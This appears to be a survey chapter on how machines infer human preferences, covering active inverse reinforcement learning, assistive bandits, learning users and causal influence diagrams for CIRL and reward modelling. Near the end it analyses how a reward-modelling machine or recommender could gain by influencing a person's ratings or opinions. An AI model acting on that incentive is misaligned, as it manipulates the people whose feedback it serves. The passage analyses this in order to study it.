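When the machine chooses the tasks, it can use the known part of the reward to measure the private part. It adds a bonus or penalty to each state and observes whether the person stays there or leaves for a reference state. Each choice halves the range in which her private reward for that state could lie, and the machine repeats the test with an adjusted bonus or penalty. If her private rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to measure each of them to within 0.001, however many states there are, because each demonstration tests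 all the states at once. The known rewards also provide a unit of measurement, so only the zero point remains arbitrary.

The tasks usually come from the outside world, and the machine proposes a policy for each one. The person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε, which is called a surprise. The machine keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere in many dimensions) containing every private reward it has not ruled out, and bases its policy on the one at the centre. Each surprise shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through the centre. The machine discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the half that remains.

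With d unknown rewards, this limits the number of surprises to 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε), regardless of the number or order of the tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is fewer than 1,100. This is a worst-case bound, but if an adversary picks the tasks, any method can be forced into a number of surprises at least proportional to d log(1/ε), because the adversary can test one reward at a time, always at the point where the machine is most uncertain, so that the machine is wrong about half the time. Being able to choose the tasks therefore saves at least a factor of d.

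If the same task comes up every day, the machine never identifies her private reward, but it doesn't need to, since it can copy her first demonstration. The guarantee requires her to notice every serious mistake and correct it. If she corrects the machine with single trajectories instead of complete policies, the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

### When person and machine want different things

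The interactive methods above assume that the machine is working for the person. But a car and a pedestrian at a crossing both need to avoid a collision while heading for different places. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow the machine's reward function to differ in any way from the other party's. The machine can observe its own rewards but has to infer the other party's. It alternates between fitting the other party's reward function to their latest interactions and adjusting its own policy to earn more reward. They prove that this process approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, though a better policy may exist.

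In a simulated navigation task with a robot and a human, the robot scored −21.1 with this method, close to the −20.2 it scored when both reward functions were known in advance. With Kleine Büning and colleagues' approach, which assumes a shared reward, the robot scored −54.2, and the simulated human scored −38.1 instead of −13.2. In a StarCraft battle where the two players did share a reward, both methods scored 18.9. Cooperative learning that relies on a shared reward can therefore do badly when the reward isn't shared, and the person may be worse off too.

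### Questions, corrections and demonstrations

Asking a question is often easier than rebuilding someone's surroundings. To compare the two, Jeon and colleagues use a framework they call reward-rational choice, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice. They specify the options the person had and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability that the person chooses each option, based on the reward of the behaviour it stands for.

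A reply can carry at most log₂ n bits, the number needed to pick it out from n options. The limits in the last column follow from this.

| Feedback | Her options | What an option stands for | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The trajectory itself | 1 |
| Switching off | Press the button or not | Stopping now or carrying on | 1 |
| Correction | Every push she could give | The robot's path, bent by that push | 3, with eight possible pushes |
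| Instruction | Everything she might say | Any path that fits the words | 5, with 32 possible instructions |
| Demonstration | Every path she could take | The path itself | 20, with ten steps and four moves at each |

The figure for demonstrations is based on 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible paths. Real demonstrations usually provide far less information, because no plausible objective would explain most of those paths, and many objectives lead to the same path. If the only question is which of three goals she is heading for, even a thousand steps can provide at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

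A question can give the machine more information than a single visit, even when both offer two options, because the machine can choose how much is at stake. At β = 1, one visit to a café gives 0.16 bits, since the two cafés differ in value to her by only 1 and noise often outweighs that difference. If the machine asks her to choose between a week of coffee from A and a week from B, the difference is 7. The Boltzmann rule then predicts that she will choose her favourite more than 99 per cent of the time, so her answer gives 0.99 bits. This assumes that she takes more care when more is at stake, which may not be true for a hypothetical question.

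Repeated observations also become less informative. After two visits to A, when the machine's probability that she prefers A is 0.88, a third visit provides only 0.07 bits of information on average. Jeon and colleagues therefore propose that a robot should each time pick the query whose reply has the highest mutual information with the reward under the robot's current beliefs.

The researchers tested active querying in eight simulated 25-by-25 grids, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the red, green and blue values of each square. The robot made ten queries, and they averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. The simulated person made no mistakes, so the robot picked queries by how much they would shrink the feasible set. Demonstrations shrank the set quickly at first but soon had little further effect. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually shrank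 it further. A robot that could use both did better than one with demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer queries than one with comparisons alone. It tended to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later.

The experiment counted each demonstration and each comparison as one query. But a person might need a minute to guide a robot across the grid and only a few seconds to compare two paths. If the aim were to save her time, comparisons could be the better choice earlier on.

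Her choice of how to respond can be informative too. Suppose she can push a robot or switch it off, and every possible push would send it through lava. If she switches it off, a robot that considers why she didn't push it becomes more confident that lava is bad. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, considering her choice in this way reduced regret, provided that she had weighed both kinds of feedback. When she picked between them at random, a robot that treated her choice as informative did worse than one that ignored it.

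### What no experiment can separate

All these methods assume that the machine knows how the person's choices depend on her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework of planners and rewards shows how much experiments can reveal without that assumption. Let p(R, E) be the behaviour of someone with planner p and reward function R in environment E.

1. Suppose p₁(R₁, E) = p₂(R₂, E) in every environment E.
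2. Whichever environment the machine picks, both pairs give her response the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.
3. The odds between the two pairs therefore never change, however many experiments the machine runs and however cleverly it chooses them.

The café-goer who likes A and the perverse one who likes B but picks what she likes least are such a pair. Unlocking doors, moving cafés or changing prices gives the machine no information about which of them it is dealing with.

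The same argument applies to questions, because a question is a situation in which the available actions are replies. When asked which coffee she would like, the perverse café-goer gives the reply that gets her the coffee she likes least, so she says "A", as the ordinary one does. The machine can use her answer to tell the two apart only if it assumes that she answers questions by a different rule from the one she uses to choose cafés, such as reporting her preferences honestly. Asking more questions can't test that assumption if she would answer them in the same perverse way.

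## What if the person is still learning what they want?

An honest answer is only useful if the person knows what she wants. Someone who has just moved to a town can't say which of its two cafés she prefers until she has tried both. Suppose coffee from café A is always worth 0.5 to her, while coffee from café B is worth 1 on good mornings and 0 on bad ones. She doesn't know how often B's coffee is good, and she can only find out by drinking it.

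This is a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Her regret is the total reward she loses compared with choosing the best option every time. If B is good on 70 mornings in 100, each visit to A adds 0.2 to her regret on average. A machine could only watch her learn, or it could also influence what she tries.

### Watching someone learn

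Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a machine that only watches a person. It sees what she does but not how much she enjoys it, and has to estimate her reward function as she goes along. They model the person in two ways. A no-regret learner may choose in any way, as long as her average regret per round shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed β, to her current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values.

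The machine's error is measured in three ways. The most lenient measure is how much reward someone would lose by taking the action the machine ranks first. A stricter one compares how a Boltzmann-rational person would choose under the estimated rewards and under the true ones. It uses KL divergence, a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The strictest is the machine's largest error in estimating the reward of any action. The machine succeeds if its average error per round shrinks to zero.

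| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by taking the top-ranked action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| Difference in Boltzmann choices | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error in any reward | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

The table is the same whether she faces one choice repeatedly or moves between states.

If the person is a no-regret learner, the machine can succeed on the lenient measure by assuming that her most recent choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and she faces a single repeated choice, the machine's total loss is at most 1 more than hers. So if her regret over 400 mornings is 20, the machine loses at most 21, or about 0.05 a morning. The machine can't succeed on the other two measures, because a no-regret learner might pick the best café on the first morning and keep going there, so her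 choices would never show how good the other café is.

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying every option, so the machine can estimate her rewards from how often she chooses each one. Suppose one café is better by 1 and β = 1, but for her first 100 mornings she thinks the two are equal. After that she knows the truth, and goes to the better one on 73 mornings in 100. From her overall frequencies, the machine would estimate the difference at about 0.47 after 200 mornings and 0.89 after 1,000, because the first 100 mornings become a smaller part of the record. The guarantee holds only once she has tried every option, and it is weaker if she chooses some options rarely.

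Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the total error in the two conjectured cases to grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from factors for β and the size of the problem. When a single choice is repeated, the result they proved implies a weaker guarantee on the lenient measure. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action the machine ranks first is at most 0.2 worse than the best. But the proved bound, unlike the conjectured one, gets worse as the rarest choice gets rarer.

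The Boltzmann learner does worse for herself by being so informative. With a fixed β she never stops making mistakes, and in the example she loses 0.27 a morning for as long as she lives there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the model requires her estimates to become perfect, and real people's estimates may not.

### What exploration gives away

The impossibility results cover every no-regret learner, including one who never explores. If the machine knows how the person explores, it may be able to learn much more. Suppose she visits two cafés in turn and drops one when its average reward falls far enough behind. The gap required is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so a café she drops after 100 visits must be about twice as far behind as one she drops after 400. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021)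 use this kind of timing to estimate the rewards themselves, and prove that the method works for two standard families of learning rule. Knowing only that she has low regret isn't enough, because if she explored at random for a fixed period and then settled on her favourite, her choices would show which option she liked best but not by how much.

Another limit applies to any learning rule. If she tries an option n times, no method can guarantee an estimate of its reward with an average error below 1/(16√n). Good learners soon try bad options only rarely, so the limit for those options falls very slowly. A typical efficient learner tries a bad option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the limit only by a factor of about 1.4.

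*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) aims to recover a learner's current beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong. It studies learners who choose at random but favour options that seem good or that they are still unsure about. The machine can work out how unsure the learner is from how often she has tried each option, provided it knows how uncertain she was to begin with and how much the rewards vary. It can then use her choice probabilities to calculate how much better she thinks one option is than another. This stops working once she settles on one option, because choosing A 999 times in 1,000 looks almost the same as always choosing it. Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of data. In one of the paper's simulations, the learner made at least 500 choices between updates, which is unrealistic for everyday decisions such as choosing a café.

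### The café she never goes back to

In this version of the newcomer example, the machine has an exact model of how she learns. She goes to whichever café has the higher average so far, counting A's average as 0.5. The machine assigns equal probability to B being good on 70% of mornings and on 30%. On her first morning she tries B, and from then on she always goes to A.

The machine can infer that her cup at B was bad. A bad cup had probability 0.3 if B is the better café and 0.7 if it is the worse one, so the probability that B is better falls from 0.5 to 0.3. She never goes back to B, so neither she nor the machine learns anything more about it, and the probability stays at 0.3 however long the machine watches.

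Something similar seems to happen to real commuters. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a strike on the London Underground in February 2014 that closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of two days. About one in 20 of the regular commuters affected kept their new route afterwards, according to a University of Cambridge summary. A machine that had watched these commuters before the strike would probably have concluded that they preferred their old routes, even though better ones were already available. The researchers estimate that the time saved in the long run outweighed the time lost during the strike, though most of the people disrupted gained nothing from it.

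### A machine that can choose for her

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the person is still learning her reward function, unlike the person in a CIRL game, and the machine can give her the experience she lacks. In each round, she suggests an option, the machine chooses that option or a different one, and she sees the reward. The machine never sees the reward, so it has to learn from her later suggestions.

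If she did know what she wanted, the machine could choose whatever she had suggested most often. Suppose A is worth 1 more to her than the alternative, and she suggests it on 73 mornings in 100. Chan and colleagues prove a bound implying that her total loss would average less than 9, however long she used the machine.

The same method can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. After one bad cup at B, the newcomer suggests A. The machine has then received one suggestion for each café, and if it breaks the tie in favour of the latest, it picks A. She can't revise her opinion of B without another cup there, so she keeps suggesting A and the machine keeps choosing it. If B is the better café, this happens at least 30 per cent of the time, and she then loses 0.2 a morning indefinitely.

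The machine can solve this by making her try each option now and then, on a schedule that becomes sparser over time. It might send her to B on mornings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 mornings she will have had at least 100 cups there, enough to tell 0.7 from 0.5, and the scheduled visits will have taken up only 1 per cent of her mornings. On mornings with no scheduled trial, the machine chooses what she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that with such a schedule the average regret shrinks to zero, provided she suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

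A short experiment can produce evidence that no amount of watching would have given. Suppose that after the first bad cup, the machine sends her to B eight more times and then observes which café she asks for. She will ask for B with probability 0.81 if it is the better café and 0.06 if it is the worse one. A request for B raises the machine's probability that B is better from 0.3 to 0.86, and a request for A lowers it to 0.08. Since B is probably worse, her expected loss over the eight visits is 0.64 in total. If the machine then follows her request, she recovers this after about 16 more mornings.

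This assumes that she drinks whatever the machine orders, but users of most recommender systems can refuse what they are offered. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a vicious circle in which a user turns down the best item because she underestimates it, and so never finds out that she was wrong. In the paper's model, the system offers two items at a time and sees only which one she takes. The paper gives a method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds as long as the user's learning converges, but the guarantee is weaker for users who learn more slowly.

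An earlier paper, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), measures how much harder it is for the system to find the best item when it sees only whether she accepts or refuses each recommendation. Cutting its chance of picking the wrong item from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly twice as many recommendations if it could see her rewards, but can take about 100 times as many when it can't.

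### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Some people who learn badly by themselves do very well with help. Suppose both cafés now have only good and bad mornings, with A good half the time and B good 70 per cent of the time. The café-goer follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, which means she stays with the same café after a good cup and switches after a bad one. By herself, she goes to B on only about 62 mornings in 100, however long she lives there, because she leaves it after every bad cup.

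But her rule tells the machine exactly how each cup was. If she has just been to A, suggesting A again means the cup was good, and suggesting B means it was bad. The machine can therefore treat her suggestions as ratings, not requests, and use the best known strategy for learning from rewards. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as the best possible learner working alone. This requires that every reward be either good or bad and that the machine know her rule. If she were actually asking for what she wanted, a machine that read her requests as ratings could serve her badly.

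The key factor is how much her suggestions reveal about the best option. Chan and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to show how much the suggestions must reveal. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the machine picks a wrong one with probability e.

1. Before she suggests anything, the uncertainty about which option is best is log₂ N bits.
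2. After the machine has made its pick, someone who knew the answer could supply it in two parts. Saying whether the pick was right takes at most 1 bit on average. If it was wrong, saying which other option is best takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits, and this is needed only a fraction e of the time.
3. The uncertainty that remains after her suggestions is therefore at most 1 + e log₂(N − 1), which is less than 1 + e log₂ N.
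4. Subtracting this from log₂ N shows that the mutual information between her suggestions and the best option must be at least (1 − e) log₂ N − 1.

With 16 options and an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. Replacing the 1 with the exact uncertainty about whether the pick was right, 0.47 bits, raises the minimum to about 3.1 bits.

Someone who already knew her favourite could convey all 4 bits with one suggestion. A learner can only pass on what she has found out, and trying a cup that is either good or bad gives her at most 1 bit. She therefore needs to try at least four cups, and in practice far more, before the machine can be right 90 per cent of the time. A machine that never lets her try enough options can't reach that accuracy, however clearly she communicates.

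### Tests with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in 2019 with four options and 50 rounds. Each option had its own probability of a good outcome, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to assist each of several simulated people, then measured the average result over 100,000 runs. The table shows how much the machine's help changed the number of good outcomes.

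| How the simulated person learns | Machine knows how she learns | Machine assumes she already knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far, sometimes picks at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option with the probability that it is best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours options she is unsure about, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
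| Gittins index (a near-optimal strategy) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index, the best strategy without help. The Gittins learner had almost nothing to gain from help and did slightly worse with it, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the network. When the machine assumed that the person already knew what she wanted, four of the five learners did worse than they did without help.

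They also measured how much information each person's first five choices gave about the best option. Across 12 learning strategies, including variants of those in the table, the correlation between this information and regret with help was −0.82. So the people whose choices revealed more were easier to help, as the bound suggests.

In a version where the machine could either choose for her or let her choose, it learned to first choose options so that she could try them, then watch her choose, and finally pick the option that seemed best. A machine trained to help someone who already knew what she wanted skipped the first step.

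A wrong model of how she learns could also do harm. The network trained on the Gittins learner made things worse for nearly every learner. The one trained on the first learner in the table helped all the others except the Gittins learner. Chan and colleagues point out that the people in these experiments were all simple programs, so the results don't establish that a machine could help real people in this way.

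### Do real people learn like this?

Later studies have tested parts of the idea on people. In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021) had 58 participants make burgers with a robot, five of them in the laboratory and the rest online. The person and the robot each chose part of the burger at the same time, and the robot detected only half of the satisfied customers. Average regret was 2.7 when the robot predicted its partner's choices and adapted to them, and 3.6 when it didn't. But the participants were learning customers' preferences rather than their own, and the robot could see some of the rewards.

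Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, study a problem closer to the newcomer's. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, and questioned them about ten features such as price, neckline and material. Nobody could answer all ten questions directly. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking to see examples, and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation.

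The researchers then built a test with simulated shoppers who become aware of a preference only when the agent gives the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five language models tested, found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. When it had to help the shopper discover them over five turns of conversation, the pair succeeded only 27.6 per cent of the time. No model got above 56 per cent for clothes, films or books. Saracay and colleagues found that the models often failed to teach the shoppers enough to recognise the right item.

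The preferences people state may also be inaccurate. The people in the sweater study never wore what they chose, so we can't tell from their answers whether the examples helped them predict what they would enjoy or just gave them something to say.

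## How can causal diagrams represent these assumptions?

Every method of learning what a person wants assumes something about what she knows, what the machine sees and which of them can affect the other. Papers on these methods use different notations, which makes their assumptions hard to compare. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents CIRL and several other proposals for safe AI in a single notation. Its diagrams show whether the machine can affect the person's behaviour, but not how rational she is.

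### Nodes and arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If rain makes the queue at café A longer, and a longer queue makes the café-goer wait longer, the graph is:

rain → queue → wait

Anyone who can change these variables can test the graph. The graph should have a path along the arrows from one variable to another if and only if changing the first from outside could change the second. For example, lengthening A's queue could make her wait longer, but it couldn't make it rain.

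A causal influence diagram adds square nodes for decisions and diamond nodes for utilities, the quantities a decision-maker is trying to increase. An arrow into a decision, called an information link, means that the decision-maker knows the value of that variable when choosing. The decision can depend only on variables with such links. If she can see A's queue before she chooses a café, an information link runs from the queue to her choice. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a basic influence diagram has only one decision-maker. CIRL needs the multi-agent version, which shows which decisions and utilities belong to each agent.

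### Three diagrams

In the diagrams below, θ is the person's objective, S₁ and S₂ are the first two states of the world, H₁ is the person's first action, and M₁ is the machine's first action. Later steps repeat the pattern.

In passive IRL, the person acts first and the machine makes a single decision, M, after the recording ends:

- θ → H₁ and S₁ → H₁. She knows her objective and the state when she acts.
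- S₁ → S₂ and H₁ → S₂. The state and her action determine the next state.
- Every recorded state and action → M. The machine sees the whole record.
- θ → U and M → U. How well the machine's decision serves her, U, depends on what she wants.

In reward modelling, the person gives feedback, F₁, on what the machine does. The machine might order her coffee each morning, and she might rate it. A program learns from the feedback to predict how good each state is for her, and this prediction is the machine's reward.

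- S₁ → M₁. The machine sees the state.
- S₁ → S₂ and M₁ → S₂. The state and the machine's action determine the next state.
- θ → F₁, S₁ → F₁ and M₁ → F₁. Her feedback depends on what she wants and on what has happened.
- S₂ → R₂ and F₁ → R₂. The reward R₂ is the program's score for S₂ after training on F₁.

In CIRL, both of them act in the same world and share its rewards:

- θ → H₁, S₁ → H₁ and S₁ → M₁. Both see the state, but only she knows θ.
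- S₁ → S₂, H₁ → S₂ and M₁ → S₂. Both actions change the world.
- H₁ → M₂. The machine sees what she did before it acts again.
- S₂ → R₂ and θ → R₂. The reward depends on the state and on what she wants.

| | Passive IRL | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What her objective affects directly | Her actions and how well the machine serves her | Her feedback | Her actions and the reward |
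| What the machine sees | The recorded states and actions | The state and the predicted rewards | The state and her actions, but no rewards |
| Can the machine's actions affect her behaviour? | No | Yes, because she gives feedback on them | Yes, because they change the states she acts in |

Reward modelling and CIRL are similar if her actions in CIRL count as feedback. The main difference Everitt and colleagues identify is the path from θ to the reward. Suppose the machine orders a coffee that turns out to be burnt, and she gives it five stars by mistake. In reward modelling, θ affects the reward only through the feedback, so her mistake raises the reward for burnt coffee, and the machine gets more reward by ordering it again. In CIRL, θ affects the reward directly. Her mistake may mislead the machine about what she likes, but the reward for burnt coffee stays low, so the machine would benefit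 from discovering that it was misled. Her actions in CIRL also accomplish tasks, whereas a rating only trains the program.

Tom Everitt and others proved a test for whether a decision-maker might benefit from controlling a variable. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a method for training agents, uses this test. In a diagram with one decision, the test requires a path from the decision through the variable to a utility. If the machine's later decisions are held fixed, M₁ → F₁ → R₂ is such a path, so in reward modelling the machine may benefit from influencing her ratings. None of the three diagrams has an arrow into θ, so none of them represents a machine that changes what she wants.

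### Seeing and setting

The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. P(y | x) is the probability of y when x happens to be true, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to make x true. To calculate P(y | do(x)), one deletes every arrow into x, because its usual causes no longer affect it, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

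Suppose B's owner opens early only when the café-goer texts to say she is coming. She prefers A by 1 and has β = 1, so she chooses B on 27 mornings in 100. Whenever B is open early, she goes there:

P(goes to B | B open early) = 1

If a machine opens B early every day, it deletes the arrow from her text to the door, and her choices stay as they were:

P(goes to B | do(B open early)) = 0.27

A machine that confused the two would conclude that she strongly prefers B. An unobserved common cause of the door and her choice could mislead it in the same way.

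The same notation can describe the case of the locked café, in which the machine unlocks B to find out which café she prefers. Let θ = 1 if she values A above B by 1, and θ = −1 if she values B above A by 1.

P(goes to A | θ = 1, do(B locked)) = P(goes to A | θ = −1, do(B locked)) = 1

P(goes to A | θ = 1, do(B open)) = 0.73

P(goes to A | θ = −1, do(B open)) = 0.27

The two objectives predict different behaviour only when B is open. If B's owner sometimes unlocks it for reasons unconnected with her, the probabilities of her actions are the same whether the machine sees B open or opens it itself. The machine could then learn just as much by waiting for B to be unlocked. If B is always locked, watching cannot show what she would do if it were open.

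An interactive machine usually sets a policy π instead of one door. Passive data show how she behaves under whatever conditions occur, P(behaviour | θ), while interaction shows how she behaves under each policy the machine tries, P(behaviour | θ, do(machine's policy = π)).

She also has to find out that B is unlocked before it can affect her choice. If she picks a café at home, where she can't see the door, there is no information link from the door to her choice, and unlocking B for one morning won't change what she picks. If the machine leaves B unlocked for a month, she will probably find out and start choosing differently. An ordinary diagram can't represent this change in how she chooses.

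### Decision rules as nodes

The arrow θ → H₁ means that her objective affects her action, but it does not specify how. The diagram is the same whether she always chooses the best option, follows the Boltzmann rule with some β, or picks what she likes least. It is also the same whether she is making coffee for herself or teaching the machine.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a framework that can represent these differences. A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram in which every arrow stands for a real causal effect. A structural causal game also puts all the randomness into separate background variables, one for each node, so we can ask what she would have done on a morning when B was shut if it had been open.

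Hammond and colleagues add a mechanism node for each variable to either kind of game. The mechanism of a decision is the decision-maker's rule for choosing. The mechanism of any other variable is the rule that sets its probabilities. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which decision rules would change if some other mechanism changed. The modeller also has to state how each decision rule responds. For example, a person might adopt the best reply to the machine's rule, or any reply that comes within a set amount of the best. Hammond and colleagues note that the framework even allows someone who minimises her own utility, so it can represent the café-goer who picks what she likes least.

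A change to the game can come before the players choose their decision rules, so that they can adapt, or afterwards, when they can't. Hammond and colleagues show how much this timing matters using a game between a worker and a firm. The worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and the firm sees only whether the worker went to university. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1, or 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains from hiring a hard-working worker and loses from hiring a lazy one.

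If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing, the firm keeps its old hiring rule, and the worker's average payoff is between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on that rule. If the firm knows in advance that a fair lottery will decide who goes, a degree no longer gives it any information about the worker. It then does best by hiring everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 4.25.

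### Telling literal from pedagogic people

The same distinction separates literal people from pedagogic ones, who act to inform the machine. In the office-supplies game, suppose a paperclip is worth 0.2 to the person and a staple 0.8. The ordinary machine makes 90 more of whichever item the person makes two of. With this machine, both kinds of person make two staples, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

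Now engineers reverse the machine's rule, so that it responds to two paperclips with 90 staples and to two staples with 90 paperclips. If they keep this secret, both kinds of person still make two staples. If they announce it, only the pedagogic person changes what she does:

| After the announcement | She makes | Machine makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 2 staples | 90 paperclips | 1.6 + 18 = 19.6 |
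| Pedagogic person | 2 paperclips | 90 staples | 0.4 + 72 = 72.4 |

For the pedagogic person, there is an arrow from the machine's decision rule to hers. For the literal person, there is none.

An arrow may also run the other way, if engineers retrain the machine whenever people's habits change. The two rules then form a loop, which can have more than one solution. Here, the ordinary code and the reversed code are both solutions. Hammond and colleagues' framework therefore gives one answer for each solution, and something outside the diagram has to determine which code the two players use.

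Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a procedure for finding arrows into decision rules. An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding all the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. In practice, the experimenter makes the change in every round so that the decision-maker has time to learn about it. When they apply the procedure to CIRL, it finds what they believe are the right arrows between mechanisms. But the next step of their method groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it wrongly treats the person and the machine as a single agent.

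The test could also miss some teaching. A person who always exaggerates her movements in front of robots is informative, but if she does it from habit, she won't adapt to a new code. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem: a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Whether the test finds an arrow depends on whether the model includes the process that produced the habit or the thermostat.

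Researchers can also try to change the person's rule directly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assign people to learn to compare short stretches of behaviour by total reward, to learn to compare them by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, or to learn neither method. Where such training works, designers can teach people the rule that the machine assumes instead of guessing which rule people use.

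### A causal network of values

In all these diagrams, θ is a single node, so they don't show why the person wants anything. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes representing a person's values as a causal network, because people care about many things their behaviour never reveals. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if you have never seen them near one, because you know they value their health.

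The main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | do(o)) + V(not x)·P(not x | do(o))] − [V(x)·P(x | do(not o)) + V(not x)·P(not x | do(not o))]

The probabilities are Miriam's own. Suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. The impact of vaccination is then −1 − (−3) = 2. If she is already immune, the impact is 0. The do-operator is there because frail people may be more likely to get vaccinated. Seeing that someone has had the vaccine would then be evidence that they are frail and prone to flu, but giving someone the vaccine doesn't make them frail. The sum should include only o's immediate effects,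 because V(x) already includes the value of whatever x leads to.

An IRL program that saw Miriam get vaccinated might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. With the network, it could infer that she wants to avoid flu and predict that she would like to know which of her colleagues are ill, although she has never demonstrated that preference. De Font-Reaulx knew of no Bayesian IRL method that included such a structure.

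This seems to add something real, but less than the paper suggests. IRL already separates reward from value when the relevant outcomes are among its states, as with the free cup on B's loyalty card. The network would help most with outcomes that the demonstrations leave out. It doesn't remove the basic ambiguity, since a reward for the injection itself would explain Miriam's visit to the clinic equally well. An experiment could help, because if she still wanted this year's vaccine after learning that it didn't work, she must value it for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues use a general version of this test to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

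To use the network, the machine must also know what Miriam believes about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that behaviour can contain this information. If an agent chose optimally under every mixture of local changes to its surroundings, then in almost all cases its choices would be enough to work out the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its utility. But such an agent would have to be right about what causes what, and people often aren't. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

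Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, adds the rule that once a variable's direct effects are fixed, its additional value should not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes. Probability passes from causes to effects, while value passes back from effects to causes. For example, a factor that raises a patient's risk of an adverse reaction to an antibiotic normally matters to whether the drug is worth taking. But if we already assume that the reaction will or won't occur, the risk factor makes no further difference.

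A machine could use the rule to decide which questions to skip, and which values to ask about again after someone learns a new causal fact. The rule works only if the graph includes every shared effect. For example, someone who thinks orange juice and a medicine are unrelated will value them separately until she learns that together they make her ill. The rule also describes how values ought to fit together, so a machine that relied on it could misread a person whose values don't fit together that way.

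### What experiments can and cannot check

The missing arrows in a diagram are often its strongest assumptions, and many of them can be tested. Researchers can test whether the machine's behaviour affects how the café-goer rates her coffee by varying the behaviour while keeping the coffee the same. Correlations are another check. Her ratings on different days tend to agree partly because the same tastes produce them, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward-modelling diagram therefore can't omit θ.

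The functions that the arrows represent are harder to check. The same diagram can describe two people with different values of β or different discount factors, so a modeller who gets every arrow right can still infer the wrong reward.

A causal diagram can be ambiguous even when its arrows are correct. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system whose reward is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user as she was at the start. In the published diagram, no path leads from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the reward, so the system seemed to have no incentive to change her opinions. But if engineers trained the model on past users' clicks, its predictions already reflect how recommendations change people. The mechanism behind users' later opinions then affects the mechanism behind the reward, and the system's policy will adapt to how easily people's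 opinions change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that tests based on paths, such as the one in *MONA*, are reliable only when no mechanisms except decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

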